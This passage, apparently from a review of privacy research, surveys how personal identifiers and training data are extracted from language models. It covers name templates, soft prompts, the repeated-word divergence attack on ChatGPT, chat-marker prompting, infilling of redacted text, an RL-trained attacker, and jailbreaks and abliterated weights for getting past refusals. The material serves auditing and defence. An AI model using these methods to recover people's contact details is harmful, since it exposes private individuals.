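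Three studies from 2023 extended this work. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* added 3,113 pairs of names and phone numbers from the same emails. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues found that scrubbing identifiers from the text before training reduces leakage but does not prevent it. *ProPILE* turned the name template into a tool that lets people enter a few of their own details and see whether the model supplies a missing one. The researchers demonstrated it on Meta's OPT-1.3B.

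### Asking more than once

Huang and colleagues gave the model one attempt per prompt. In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2025) measured what an attacker gains from hundreds of attempts. They tried to recover the email addresses of 308 people from GPT-J-6B, an EleutherAI model trained on the Pile, and assumed that the attacker already had information about 64 others.

An attacker can use that information by putting other people's names and addresses in the prompt as examples, or by putting a real training passage about somebody else before the name template. An attacker with access to the weights can also train a "soft prompt", a sequence of numerical inputs that replaces ordinary words and makes the model more likely to output addresses.

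| Prompt | Best single query | Any query succeeds | Queries per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name template | 2.6% | 14.0% | 256 |
| Template and other people's addresses | 8.1% | 23.4% | 440 |
| Template and soft prompt | 8.1% | 21.7% | 164 |
| Template and another person's training text | 8.8% | 28.9% | 768 |
| True training prefix | 15.6% | 39.0% | 256 |

The name template gained the most, with a rate 5.4 times that of its best single query. The gain would be about 3.6 times if measured against the higher 3.9% that the best template recovered in the paper's separate single-query tests. The 39.0% for the true prefix is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 33.6% for what appears to be the same test.

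The choice of examples mattered more than their number. With one template, two well-chosen pairs of names and addresses worked about as well as 32. Nakka and colleagues also retrained the soft prompt after each round on the addresses it had recovered. Over ten rounds, the average rate rose from between 4% and 7%, depending on the template, to between 8% and 10.5%. This works only if the attacker can tell which addresses are correct, for example by sending an email to each.

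Phone numbers were much harder to recover than email addresses. Among 436 people, 256 queries with name templates found the phone numbers of about two people (0.5%), while true prefixes found those of 11.7%. Nakka and colleagues point out that part of an email address often comes from its owner's name, whereas a phone number does not.

Each extra attempt also adds a chance of a lucky guess, so these rates need to be compared with those for people whose addresses were not in the training data, using the same number of queries.

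### Real addresses among invented ones

Most of the identifiers a model writes are not real, which is a problem for an attacker who is not looking for anyone in particular. Makhlouf and colleagues measured this on seven models trained on the Pile: four sizes of Pythia, two of GPT-Neo, and GPT-J-6B. Each run gave one model 5,000 prompts, using one of three prompt styles and one random seed. The 63 runs produced 315,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens each.

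The researchers checked the outputs against their list of Enron identifiers, which contained 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers. They counted each value only once per run, even if the model repeated it.

Given targeted requests, GPT-Neo 1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 different email-like strings per run, of which 27 were on the list. It also wrote 939 different phone numbers, of which 15 were on the list. Another team had earlier reported 245 addresses and 27 phone numbers from the same model and prompts, but had not checked them against the training data. Counting strings in the right format is therefore a poor measure of leakage.

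A blank email header worked much better than a request. The table gives the average number of verified addresses per run.

| Model | Blank header | Targeted request | First words of a training email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Pythia 410M | 88 | 3 | 75 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 172 | 27 | 163 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 263 | 18 | 184 |
| GPT-J 6B | 374 | 114 | 413 |

The blank header contains no text from any real email, but it looks like the start of one, and a base model continues a document the way similar documents continued in training. An attacker who knew only the format of the training documents did about as well as one who had a real opening line. The comparison is a little unfair to both targeted requests and real text. The list covers only Enron, so if a targeted request brings up a real address from another part of the Pile, it isn't counted. The real text was the first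 twelve words of an email, which may be far from the address, whereas Huang and colleagues used the words directly before it. For phone numbers, real text did help GPT-J, which produced 180 verified numbers per run, compared with 76 from the blank header.

Larger models leaked more. The four Pythia models had the same training data in the same order, so comparing them isolates the effect of size. With the blank header, verified addresses rose from 1 per run at 70 million parameters to 263 at 1.4 billion. The share of generated addresses that were on the list also rose, from 0.3% for the smallest Pythia to 4.1% for the largest and 7.5% for GPT-J. GPT-Neo and Pythia models of similar size showed no consistent difference.

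Repetition mattered even more than size. Makhlouf and colleagues grouped the listed values by how often they occur in the training data, then counted how many in each group turned up in at least one of the 63 runs.

| Occurrences in training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 (0.3%) | 135 of 8,566 (1.6%) |
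| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 (0.3%) | 64 of 4,323 (1.5%) |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

An email address in a signature can easily occur 50 times in the training data, because every reply that quotes the message copies the signature. The fifth of addresses that occurred at least 14 times made up 83% of those recovered. The risk therefore falls mainly on people whose details are repeated, though three of the recovered addresses appeared only once.

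### Numbers that match by chance

Finding a generated phone number in the training data does not prove that the model memorized it. Office numbers often come in blocks that share their first digits, so a model that has learned those digits can produce a real number by chance.

Suppose a large company uses one telephone exchange, which is the set of 10,000 numbers that share an area code and the next three digits, and 4,000 of those numbers are on the auditor's list. If a model has learned the first six digits from the company's letterhead and generates the last four at random, each number it produces has a 40% chance of being on the list. If it produces 200 different numbers in that exchange, the audit will count about 80 of them as verified leaks, although the model has memorized none of them.

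The auditor can estimate these chance matches by counting the different numbers the model wrote in each exchange (n) and the listed numbers in that exchange (g), then adding up the results:

expected chance matches = Σ n × g / 10,000

Suppose that 150 of the 200 numbers, instead of 80, are on the list. If the model memorized m of them and made up the others, then m + 0.4 × (200 − m) = 150, so m is about 117. The calculation assumes that made-up endings are spread evenly over the exchange. If the model produces round numbers more often, the auditor needs a baseline that accounts for this.

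The baseline for chance matches has to be local because models don't generate area codes at random. Makhlouf and colleagues' list contains 27,262 of the ten billion possible ten-digit strings, so a completely random string would have about a three-in-a-million chance of matching. That figure can understate how often a model's output would match by chance.

Some of the recovered phone numbers may be chance matches. The recovery rate is about 1.5% whether a phone number occurs once or five times in the training data, while the rate for email addresses in the same range is about 0.3%. Lucky guesses would produce a constant minimum rate like this because they match rare and common numbers equally often. Chance cannot plausibly explain the 26.3% recovery rate for the most repeated numbers.

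### Guessing from the prompt

Chance matches can happen with any prompt, but guessing is easier when the prompt contains part of the answer. For a prompt p and a target s, Luo and colleagues calculate this overlap, the cue, as

c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

LCS is the length of the longest run of characters that the prompt and the target share, and |s| is the target's length. Before comparing them, the program converts both to lower case and removes spaces and punctuation. For phone numbers, it keeps only the digits. A cue of 0 means the prompt shares no characters with the target, and a cue of 1 means it contains the whole target.

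For an email address, the program scores the part before the @ sign and the domain separately, drops endings such as ".com", and averages the two scores, weighted by length. For example, the prompt "The email of Jane Doe is" contains all seven letters of "janedoe" from the invented address jane.doe@gmail.com. It also contains four of the five letters of "gmail", because "mail" is part of "email". The cue is (7 + 4) / 12, or about 0.92. Luo and colleagues suspect that the word "email" in English prompts does push models towards Gmail addresses.

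The researchers then calculate the hit rate only for prompts whose cue is below a threshold τ:

HR(τ) = the share of targets recovered exactly, among prompts with c(s, p) < τ

If a model has memorized identifiers, it should still recover some of them when τ is low.

The three models are from the mGPT family, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and were trained on mC4, a public web collection. Given the 100 tokens before each target, the largest model recovered 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average cue was 0.90 for recovered addresses and 0.50 for missed ones, compared with 0.85 and 0.18 for phone numbers. For email prompts with a cue below 0.5, the recovery rate was close to zero in all 32 languages. Half of the recovered phone numbers were French, and many of these had near-duplicates in the data.

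With name templates, the largest model recovered 172 addresses (0.06%), 143 of them at Gmail. Phone numbers rarely appeared in the output. In the few Russian cases where they did, the digits were part of an email address in the prompt.

High cues alone do not prove that the model was guessing, because it may have memorized an address that contains its owner's name. Comparison with unseen data provides better evidence. Luo and colleagues ran the same tests on 16,826 further examples whose email addresses were not in the training data. At every cue threshold, the model recovered these addresses about as often as those in its training data.

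The researchers also asked for lists of email addresses without giving a name or other context. In 640,000 continuations, the largest model produced 140 real addresses, and the output included generic ones such as those beginning "info@".

Luo and colleagues' data collection may overstate how common guessing is on the web as a whole. When a passage contained several names, they kept it only if one name clearly belonged with the address, for instance because the address contained it. That rule favours addresses that are easy to guess. The cue also misses some hints, such as a mention of Houston in the prompt, which suggests an area code but shares no digits with the phone number.

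### Prompts in another language

In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of prompts while trying to keep their content. The original prompts were the 200 tokens before each of 9,005 Twitter handles, 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers in English passages from Pile-CC, the part of the Pile drawn from a general web crawl. Google's Gemma 3 model translated these prompts into French, German, Italian and Spanish, with instructions to keep the exact meaning, structure and formatting. Other models paraphrased them in English and the four other languages, with instructions to leave names, dates and other details unchanged.

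The researchers then tested three models trained mainly on English text from the Pile and four multilingual models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. They ran each prompt once, with greedy decoding. The table shows how many identifiers one Pile model and one multilingual model recovered.

| | Llama 3.2 3B: handles | emails | phones | GPT-J 6B: handles | emails | phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
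| Original English | 548 | 329 | 388 | 1,020 | 726 | 495 |
| Italian translation | 501 | 192 | 103 | 450 | 114 | 16 |
| English paraphrase | 127 | 78 | 34 | 284 | 226 | 50 |

Llama produced 501 handles from Italian prompts, which is 91.4% of its English total and the highest proportion in the study. The highest proportion for email addresses was 69.2%, from the larger Qwen model with Spanish prompts, and the highest for phone numbers was 28.6%. The English-centred models' totals fell much more when the prompts were translated, and their phone number totals never exceeded about 4% of the English figures.

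Nazare and colleagues tested three times as many handles as phone numbers, so the raw counts for the two can't be compared as rates. They write that handles leak at far higher rates than email addresses, and email addresses at higher rates than phone numbers. This ranking matches the raw counts for most of the models, but Llama 3.2 3B, given the original English prompts, recovered 12.9% of the phone numbers tested and only 6.1% of the handles. Phone numbers leaked readily when the wording was exact, but were the most sensitive to any change in it.

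If the Italian version of a passage had already been online, a model might have memorized it separately. To check this, the researchers took 200 translated passages for each type of identifier and searched the web for distinctive phrases from them. They looked up the resulting pages in the Common Crawl archive, kept any copies older than the translation, and compared their text with the passages. No page contained any of the passages word for word. The closest match was 47% similar, below the 90% required to count as a copy.

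This makes it unlikely that the models had seen the translations, but it leaves two gaps. The search found an average of only about 0.05 older archived copies per query, so the team had very few pages to compare. A company's Italian website may also give the same handle or address in different words, and a search for the translated passage would not find it. Neither Meta nor Alibaba has confirmed that its models trained on the English passages, so the origin of that text is uncertain too.

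To investigate how translated prompts can work, Nazare and colleagues compared the models' internal activations for different versions of the same passage. In the multilingual models, a close translation generally produced activations more similar to the English original's than an English paraphrase did, most clearly in the middle layers. They conclude that these models link a memorized passage to its content in a way that depends only partly on the language. German phone prompts were an exception, with activations less similar to the original's than those of the English paraphrase.

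Paraphrasing reduced recovery sharply. English paraphrases kept roughly a quarter to a third of the handles and email addresses, and paraphrases in other languages kept about a tenth. By the study's own automatic measure, the Italian and Spanish versions often failed to preserve the meaning, so part of that drop is unrelated to memorization.

### Whether the findings conflict

Luo and colleagues found almost no memorized identifiers, while Makhlouf and colleagues recovered nearly 3,000 different ones, and Nazare and colleagues recovered hundreds even from translated prompts. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the three studies tested different things.

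| | Makhlouf and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Nazare and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | mGPT, 13 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
| Source of identifiers | Enron emails | Web pages in 32 languages | English web pages |
| Main prompts | Blank header, request, opening words | Preceding 100 tokens, name template | Preceding 200 tokens, translation, paraphrase |
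| What counts as a leak | Any value on the Enron list | The exact target, analysed by cue | The exact target, whatever the cue |

The choice of targets alone can greatly change the recovery rate. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J on the Enron emails and recovered 333 addresses, or 0.95%. Nakka and colleagues recovered 19.8% with the same model and emails, using 100-token prefixes. The first rate implies a sample of about 35,000 addresses, whereas the second comes from 308 selected people. Addresses that appear only a few times are rarely recovered, so a broad sample will have a low rate, while a small selected one can have a high rate if it contains many frequent correspondents. Repetition probably explains much of the difference, though neither study reports how often its targets occur.

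The main dispute is whether models can produce real identifiers that the prompt does not suggest. The blank header is good evidence that they can. It contains no name, so it gives almost no cue to any address, yet GPT-J produced 374 real addresses from it per run. Some of these may be combinations of a common name and the company's address pattern. But the model recovered the most repeated addresses at more than 100 times the rate of those that appeared once in its training data, and combining names at random would not produce that difference. Luo and colleagues' plain requests returned almost nothing, which is consistent with this evidence because Makhlouf and colleagues also found that requests work badly on base models.

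The translated prompts are weaker evidence, because Nazare and colleagues did not measure cues. A name like Jane Doe stays the same in Italian, so a model that guesses @janedoe from an English page can make the same guess from the translation. The researchers also note that handles tend to appear close to matching usernames. Some of the 91% may therefore be handles that the model guessed correctly in both languages.

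Llama 3.2 3B's correct phone numbers are hard to explain as digits copied from a fax number in the prompt. Translation leaves those digits unchanged, but the model gave only 103 correct phone numbers in Italian, compared with 388 in English. It still wrote a phone number after 1,971 of the 3,000 Italian prompts. Paraphrasing the prompts also eliminated most of the email addresses, although the paraphrases were supposed to keep every name. Many of the original hits must have depended on the exact wording, as one would expect of memorized text. However, a paraphrase can also move the words that lead up to the identifier, so that the model continues with something else.

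The findings are mostly compatible. Models guess many email addresses from people's names, and a test without a control counts those guesses as leaks. Models also memorize identifiers, especially those that appear often in the training data. Luo and colleagues are right about the models they tested, but their broader claim that cues explain most reported leakage does not fit the Enron results. Running Nazare and colleagues' translated prompts on handles that the models had never seen, and reporting the cue for each, would settle most of the remaining disagreement.

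### When a guess is correct

Makhlouf and colleagues count an address as leaked even if the model guessed it from a pattern, because a real person's contact details are exposed either way. Luo and colleagues treat such guesses as a reason to lower estimates of privacy risk. A guess is a false alarm for someone who wants to know whether the model stores their data, but the source of the address may not matter if they want to know whether the model will help a stranger reach them.

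The harm from a correct guess depends on what it adds to what the stranger already knew. The model adds almost nothing for someone who already knows Jane Doe's name and employer, since Huang and colleagues' simple naming rules guessed better than GPT-Neo. It adds more if it combines scattered hints that few people would put together, or if it makes thousands of guesses for someone who can easily test them.

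A string also does more harm when it appears with the right name. A random phone number doesn't identify its owner, but printing it next to the owner's name after a prompt about a debt or an illness is a disclosure. Makhlouf and colleagues' count does not separate these cases, because it records only whether a value is real, not whose name the model put beside it. Name templates test the link between name and number, and they recovered far fewer phone numbers than true prefixes did.

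Deleting Jane Doe's email address from the training data can stop a model from memorizing it, but the model can still construct it from her name and her employer's address format.

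## Chat models and models fine-tuned on private records

Most models tested in extraction research, including Pythia and GPT-J, are base models, but most people use chat models. A chat model that declines to give out a phone number may still have the number in its weights. Post-training and any fine-tuning by a later owner may also have added other people's data.

### What assistant training hides

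In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that their usual method for downloadable models, giving the model a passage to continue, did not work on ChatGPT. The service inserts the chat markers itself, so the model begins a reply instead of continuing the passage. Some explicit requests to continue a text also failed. When asked to continue a sentence about the number of staff at the BBC, ChatGPT replied that the user had not provided enough information, although it had memorized the passage.

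The team generated 50 million tokens by asking ChatGPT to repeat short random snippets and then continue them. Only 0.02% of the output belonged to a 50-token sequence that also appeared in their merged web dataset. The rate for a sibling model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation was 0.85%. On this evidence, ChatGPT looked more private than any other model in the study.

The researchers then found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word indefinitely could make it abandon its conversational style. After several hundred repetitions, it began to write other text, which was often nonsense but sometimes copied word for word from its training data. This "divergence attack" produced training text at 150 times the normal rate. With $200 of queries, the team recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

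Nasr and colleagues checked 15,000 outputs for personal details such as names, contact details and birthdays, and found that 16.9% contained personal information that also appeared in the merged dataset. Among outputs with apparent personal information, 85.8% contained actual personal information. That share is far higher than in the Enron tests of base models, but searching nine terabytes of web text will also confirm far more strings than searching one company's emails.

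The attack worked only with words that are a single token. In the sibling model, the probability of another repetition fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repeats, but the model could repeat words of two or three tokens thousands of times. Nasr and colleagues suspect that long repetition acts like the marker that separates documents in the training data, after which a model starts afresh. They found some support for this in LLaMA 7B, where the internal activations for a token repeated many times came to resemble those for the start-of-text marker. OpenAI prevents users from entering its document marker, but anyone running an open-weight model can enter that model's marker.

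The attack did not work on any other commercial model the team tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. In a follow-up test, the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them exactly, while the sibling model completed 75%. These passages are unusually well memorized, so the 75% figure does not measure memorization in general. An audit that used only a standard prefix test on the chat model would have missed more than 90% of these passages, even though the model had already produced them under another prompt. Nasr and colleagues think ChatGPT's training as an assistant probably suppresses the completions. They believe the memorized text survives because fine-tuning is far shorter than pretraining and makes the model forget very little.

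An auditor can avoid the problem by testing the base model, if the developer has released it. Alibaba published both base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B, while nobody outside OpenAI could test the base model behind ChatGPT. If only the chat version is available, the auditor can leave out the chat markers or try to get round the refusals with prompts known as jailbreaks. These typically wrap the request in a story, translate it, encode it or reword it. Some people edit the weights to suppress refusals, then publish the result as an "abliterated" model. Refusal training therefore offers little protection against someone with their own copy of the model.

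Testing the base model has one large gap, though. It cannot reveal anything that the developer added in post-training.

### The chat format as a prompt

Chat models learn the chat format, including its markers for each speaker's turn, only in post-training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a model would associate those markers with its post-training examples. They prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the markers that open a new document and a user's turn. The model wrote a user's question and then answered it.

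OLMo 2 suits this experiment because its post-training data is public, including about 939,000 question-answer pairs for supervised fine-tuning. The team generated a million samples and looked for the training example closest to each one.

To measure closeness, they used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Treated as a vector, each list has length 1, so the similarity of two texts a and b is the dot product of their vectors:

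similarity(a, b) = v(a) · v(b)

A score of 1 means that the vectors are identical. For each sample, the program removed the chat markers, computed the score against every training example and kept the highest. Barbero and colleagues counted a sample as memorized if its highest score was above 0.95, a threshold they chose after reading randomly selected pairs at different scores.

They compared this with the more common edit similarity, which is 1 minus the ratio of the character-level edit distance to the length of the longer text. Google's Gemini 2.5 report used a threshold of 0.9 for approximate memorization. At that threshold, almost none of 100,000 samples from OLMo 2 counted as memorized.

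String matching missed some outputs that clearly reproduced training data. In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same numbers, working and answer, but different wrong options. The embedding score was 0.986 and the edit similarity 0.70. In another, the model reproduced a question about a bank loan almost word for word, but the edit similarity was only 0.43 because the training example also had answer options and a worked solution. Barbero and colleagues conclude that string matching undercounts extraction at least tenfold.

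### Similar meaning and copied records

The tenfold figure describes the difference between two definitions of a match. It does not mean the model leaked ten times as many records, because two texts can have nearly the same meaning but differ in every detail that identifies someone.

In an example from the paper's appendix, OLMo 2 generated a maths problem about Emily, who was 54 inches tall last year and has a brother. The matching training example has Emily at 55 inches with a sister, yet the pair still scores 0.95. These differences hardly matter in a maths exercise, but in a medical file the output would have the wrong measurement and the wrong relative.

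Barbero and colleagues mainly asked whether a competitor could recover a developer's valuable training data, and their measure suits that question. They trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 examples generated this way, and it came close to the original on most of eight benchmarks, though it scored 50% on following instructions, compared with the original's 66%. They accept that exact or very close matching is the right test for data such as credit card numbers.

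The 0.95 threshold also lacks a control. The researchers did not score comparable questions and answers that OLMo 2 had never seen, so nobody knows how often ordinary maths problems pass it simply because they resemble one another. High scores seem easy to reach, since the average best score was 0.857 with only the new-document marker as a prompt and 0.892 with the user marker added. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LeakAgent*, rejected embeddings for their own extraction work because embeddings gave overly high scores to outputs that only partly resembled the target.

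Embeddings are still useful for finding the training record that an output most resembles, even if the model has rearranged the record's contents. The auditor can then check whether the names and numbers match exactly.

Barbero and colleagues found that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model that its developers trained on maths problems by reinforcement learning, reproduced a training question word for word. This is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and does not directly train the model to repeat the question. The probability of the model generating some training questions nevertheless rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

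Supervised fine-tuning raises a similar puzzle. Developers usually train the model only on the answer A and use the question Q as context, which might seem to protect whatever the user typed. Barbero and colleagues saw models reproduce questions anyway. They suggest that a training step of size η changes the log-probability of the question by approximately

η ∇log P(A | Q) · ∇log P(Q)

The answer's gradient is the change to the weights that most increases the probability of the answer, and the question's gradient is the change that most increases the probability of the question. If the two point in broadly the same direction, training on the answer also makes the question more likely. The researchers offer this explanation as speculation. They also found that the model was more likely to reproduce examples that resembled text from earlier training stages, which may be a simpler explanation.

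The privacy risk depends on what the developer put in the post-training data. Maths problems don't expose anyone's private information, but if the developer trains on conversations with real users, the users' prompts may describe an illness or include a CV.

### Email addresses after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on an organization's own records creates a more direct risk, which researchers can measure because they know which records were used. In PII-Scope, Nakka and colleagues repeated their attacks on a fine-tuned version of GPT-J-6B, targeting the same 308 people from the Enron emails. The table shows the share of email addresses they recovered.

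| Prompt | Original model, any query | Fine-tuned model, best single query | Fine-tuned model, any query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name template | 14.0% | 20.8% | 58.1% |
| Template and other people's addresses | 23.4% | 27.9% | 60.4% |
| Template and soft prompt | 21.7% | 31.2% | 53.6% |
| Template and another person's training text | 28.9% | 29.9% | 62.3% |
| True training prefix | 33.6% | 49.6% | 73.1% |

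Fine-tuning increased address recovery most for the name template. A single query to the fine-tuned model with the best template found 20.8% of addresses, eight times as many as with the original model, and 256 queries found 58.1%. An attacker who knew only a name recovered less than half as many addresses as one who had the text of an email when querying the original model, but about four fifths as many when querying the fine-tuned model. This matters because names are easy to obtain.

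Some of the increase may come from better guessing, since a model trained on more of a company's emails learns how the company forms its email addresses. Interpreting these rates therefore also requires a comparison with people outside the training data. GPT-J's pretraining data, the Pile, already included the Enron emails, so these rates may not apply to people whose details appear only in the fine-tuning data.

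### Filling in a redacted copy

Suppose a court orders a hospital to release a set of letters, and the hospital blacks out the phone numbers first. If the hospital has also trained a model on the originals, someone with both the redacted letters and the model can try to recover the numbers.

Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, tested this on diffusion language models, a newer type of text generator. These models learn to restore randomly hidden tokens in a passage, so they can fill a gap anywhere in a text by using the words on both sides, whereas an ordinary language model works from left to right.

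Researchers fine-tuned two open-weight diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on five passes over 10,000 Enron messages. They then hid only the email addresses or phone numbers in passages from those messages and had the models restore them.

| Model | Email addresses restored exactly | Phone numbers restored exactly |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA before fine-tuning | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| LLaDA after fine-tuning | 40.5% | 28.9% |
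| Dream before fine-tuning | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Dream after fine-tuning | 10.8% | 35.8% |

The phone numbers are the more convincing evidence. Models that had not been fine-tuned restored almost none of them from the same surrounding text, so the context alone does not reveal the numbers. Fine-tuning could also have taught the models Enron's address format and telephone exchanges, and testing on messages held out of the training would have controlled for that better. LLaDA's rate for phone numbers rises to 41.3% if two wrong tokens are allowed, and an attacker could try the remaining possibilities one by one.

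Without the redacted copy, the same models leaked far less. When Wang and Asokan gave LLaDA only the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage, it recovered 1.95% of the email addresses in the rest. When they gave it 25 tokens at each end instead, it recovered 6.33%. An audit that uses only prefixes, as nearly all audits of ordinary models do, would therefore understate the risk from a diffusion model.

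Diffusion models do not necessarily leak more than ordinary ones, however. After the same fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B recovered 35.9% of email addresses from the text before each one, compared with 16.3% for LLaDA. An attacker with a redacted copy can also use the text after the gap with an ordinary model. The attacker generates 16 candidates, appends the following text to each, and keeps the version with the highest average probability per token under the model. This raised Llama's rate to 49.9%, above LLaDA's best result.

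Wang and Asokan also tested whether later assistant training would remove the Enron data. They trained the fine-tuned LLaDA further on Tulu 3, a public set of instructions and responses. Recovery of email addresses fell for every type of prompt, but recovery of phone numbers stayed about the same or rose slightly for three of the four types. They suggest that training on ordinary prose overwrites email addresses more readily than unusual strings of digits. Whatever the reason, a company that fine-tunes a model on its records cannot assume that later assistant training will remove them.

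A model that can work backwards from a response to its prompt can leak data in a way that ordinary models do not. After fine-tuning LLaDA on 10,000 pairs from Tulu 3, the researchers gave it a response and had it fill in the user's prompt. It recovered the exact prompt in 3.4% of cases, all with short prompts and responses. Someone who finds a chatbot's published answer might therefore learn what the user had asked, if the exchange was later used as training data.

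Organizations often use a cheaper form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Results are mixed on whether LoRA reduces memorization. With text revealed at both ends, LLaDA recovered fewer Enron email addresses after LoRA than after full fine-tuning (4.55% compared with 6.33%). On a sample of text from the Pile, however, it restored more passages word for word after LoRA than after full fine-tuning (0.72% compared with 0.41%).

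### Booking records in task bots

Companies also fine-tune models to take bookings. Such a task bot keeps a structured summary of what the customer wants, called a dialogue state, for example a Spanish restaurant at 19:00 for three people, with a contact number. Developers include these dialogue states in the training data. In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on MultiWOZ, a public dataset of 8,438 conversations about services such as restaurants, trains and hotels, and then tried to recover the dialogue states from the model.

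An attacker with no information about a customer can prompt the bot with the label that introduces a summary and let it write the rest. In 10,000 random samples, about 14% of the distinct summaries matched the training data. The attacker can then rank the summaries to pick out likely matches. Ranking by probability alone works poorly because the model also gives high probabilities to common requests, so Zhang and colleagues ranked summaries by how much more predictable each became when it followed the label. Up to 42% of the 100 highest-ranked summaries were correct.

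An attacker who already has part of a record can ask the model for the rest. The best method used fragments of the training data and access to token probabilities. Its precision was over 70% for whole summaries and 100% for individual values, again among the 100 highest-ranked outputs.

These percentages make the leakage look worse than it is because the criteria for success are loose. A summary counts as extracted if it matches any part of any training record, so "a train on Friday for two people" is a success, although it could describe thousands of trips. A value counts if it occurs anywhere in the training data, even in another customer's booking. The model's first choice was the value that belonged in the record only 20% to 30% of the time, so an attacker trying to complete a particular person's itinerary would usually get a plausible detail from someone else's.

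The study identifies a cause of memorization that developers can fix. Each turn of a conversation becomes a separate training example, and each example repeats the summary so far. In a ten-turn conversation, the customer's first request appears ten times. The summaries that Zhang and colleagues extracted with short prompts were the ones that appeared most often in the training data. They propose training on each conversation as a whole, with every detail recorded once. Differential privacy would more generally limit the influence of any one record.

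Zhang and colleagues did not try to extract the customers' own words. They considered this impossible because training uses those words only as context and never teaches the model to produce them. Barbero and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption by recovering questions from OLMo 2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero, so an audit of a real booking service should test whether customers' words can be extracted.

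### Training a model to write the prompts

People wrote nearly all the prompts in these experiments. In LeakAgent, Nie and colleagues trained one language model to write prompts that make another reveal its training data. After the target responds to a prompt, a program searches the target's training corpus for the text closest to the response. A closer match gives the attacking model a larger reward, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write prompts like those that received large rewards.

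The program gives partial credit based on how many words would have to change to produce an exact copy, because the attacker would almost never earn a reward if only exact copies counted. It also gives a bonus for prompts that differ from earlier successful ones, since the attacker might otherwise keep using one kind of prompt. In the first stage of training, the attacker searches broadly for passages that the target seems likely to output. In the second, it concentrates on extracting more of those passages.

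The researchers tested this on OLMo, with 20,000 queries for each method.

| Method | Queries that produced training text |
|---|---|
| Repeated-word prompt from the ChatGPT attack | 0.04% |
| Repeated end-of-text markers | 0.1% |
| LeakAgent's starting prompt | 0.1% |
| LeakAgent after the first stage | 0.2% |
| LeakAgent after both stages | 5.9% |

About 1,180 of LeakAgent's queries succeeded, compared with 8 for the repeated word. Many of these successes may have extracted the same text, because the second stage targets passages that the first has already picked out. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods extracted only a very small part of the corpus, that some training runs failed, and that the attacker often produced random combinations of tokens instead of readable prompts.

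The larger obstacle for an auditor is that computing the reward requires a searchable copy of the training data. An outsider testing Llama or Qwen doesn't have one, and could at best train the attacker on a fully open model and hope the attacker's prompts also work on the model being tested.

### Deciding whether a response discloses anything

Automated prompting produces far more responses than people can read, so auditors use other models to sort them. These are either guard models, trained to label text as safe or unsafe, or general-purpose chat models instructed to act as judges. *PrivacyEvalClaw* (Nakka, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how well these evaluators agree. The study put 25,000 jailbreak prompts to five open-weight models, two of them abliterated. The prompts concerned 50 people, most of them from the Enron emails, and asked for 70 kinds of personal information, from passport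 numbers to medical records.

The evaluators disagreed widely about which of the resulting 125,000 responses were leaks. Some labelled a response as a leak if it merely explained how to find someone's address, while others required the address itself. They also differed on fictional stories and on answers with part of the information blacked out.

Other disagreements were plain errors. Given a prompt for a woman's taxpayer number in encoded form, the model returned a string that decodes to "Aladdin:open sesame". The model had probably memorized this stock example from documentation for web passwords, and it reveals nothing about anyone. One guard model wrongly decoded the string as 123456789 and labeled it an apparent taxpayer number.

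PrivacyEvalClaw is an agent that judges whether a response is a disclosure. It can use 33 tools, including guard models, decoders and detectors for personal information. The researchers compared its judgments with human labels on 350 responses, 218 of which were labeled as disclosures. The table also gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

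| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 12 guard models | 50.7% | −0.02 |
| Best single guard model | 69.2% | 0.34 |
| Majority of 5 judge models | 70.4% | 0.34 |
| Best single judge model | 80.3% | 0.60 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw with Qwen3.5-27B | 81.1% | 0.63 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw with Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.4% | 0.71 |

The majority vote of the guard models agreed with people less often than the 62% that would result from labelling every response a disclosure. Auditors should not rely on general safety filters to identify disclosures.

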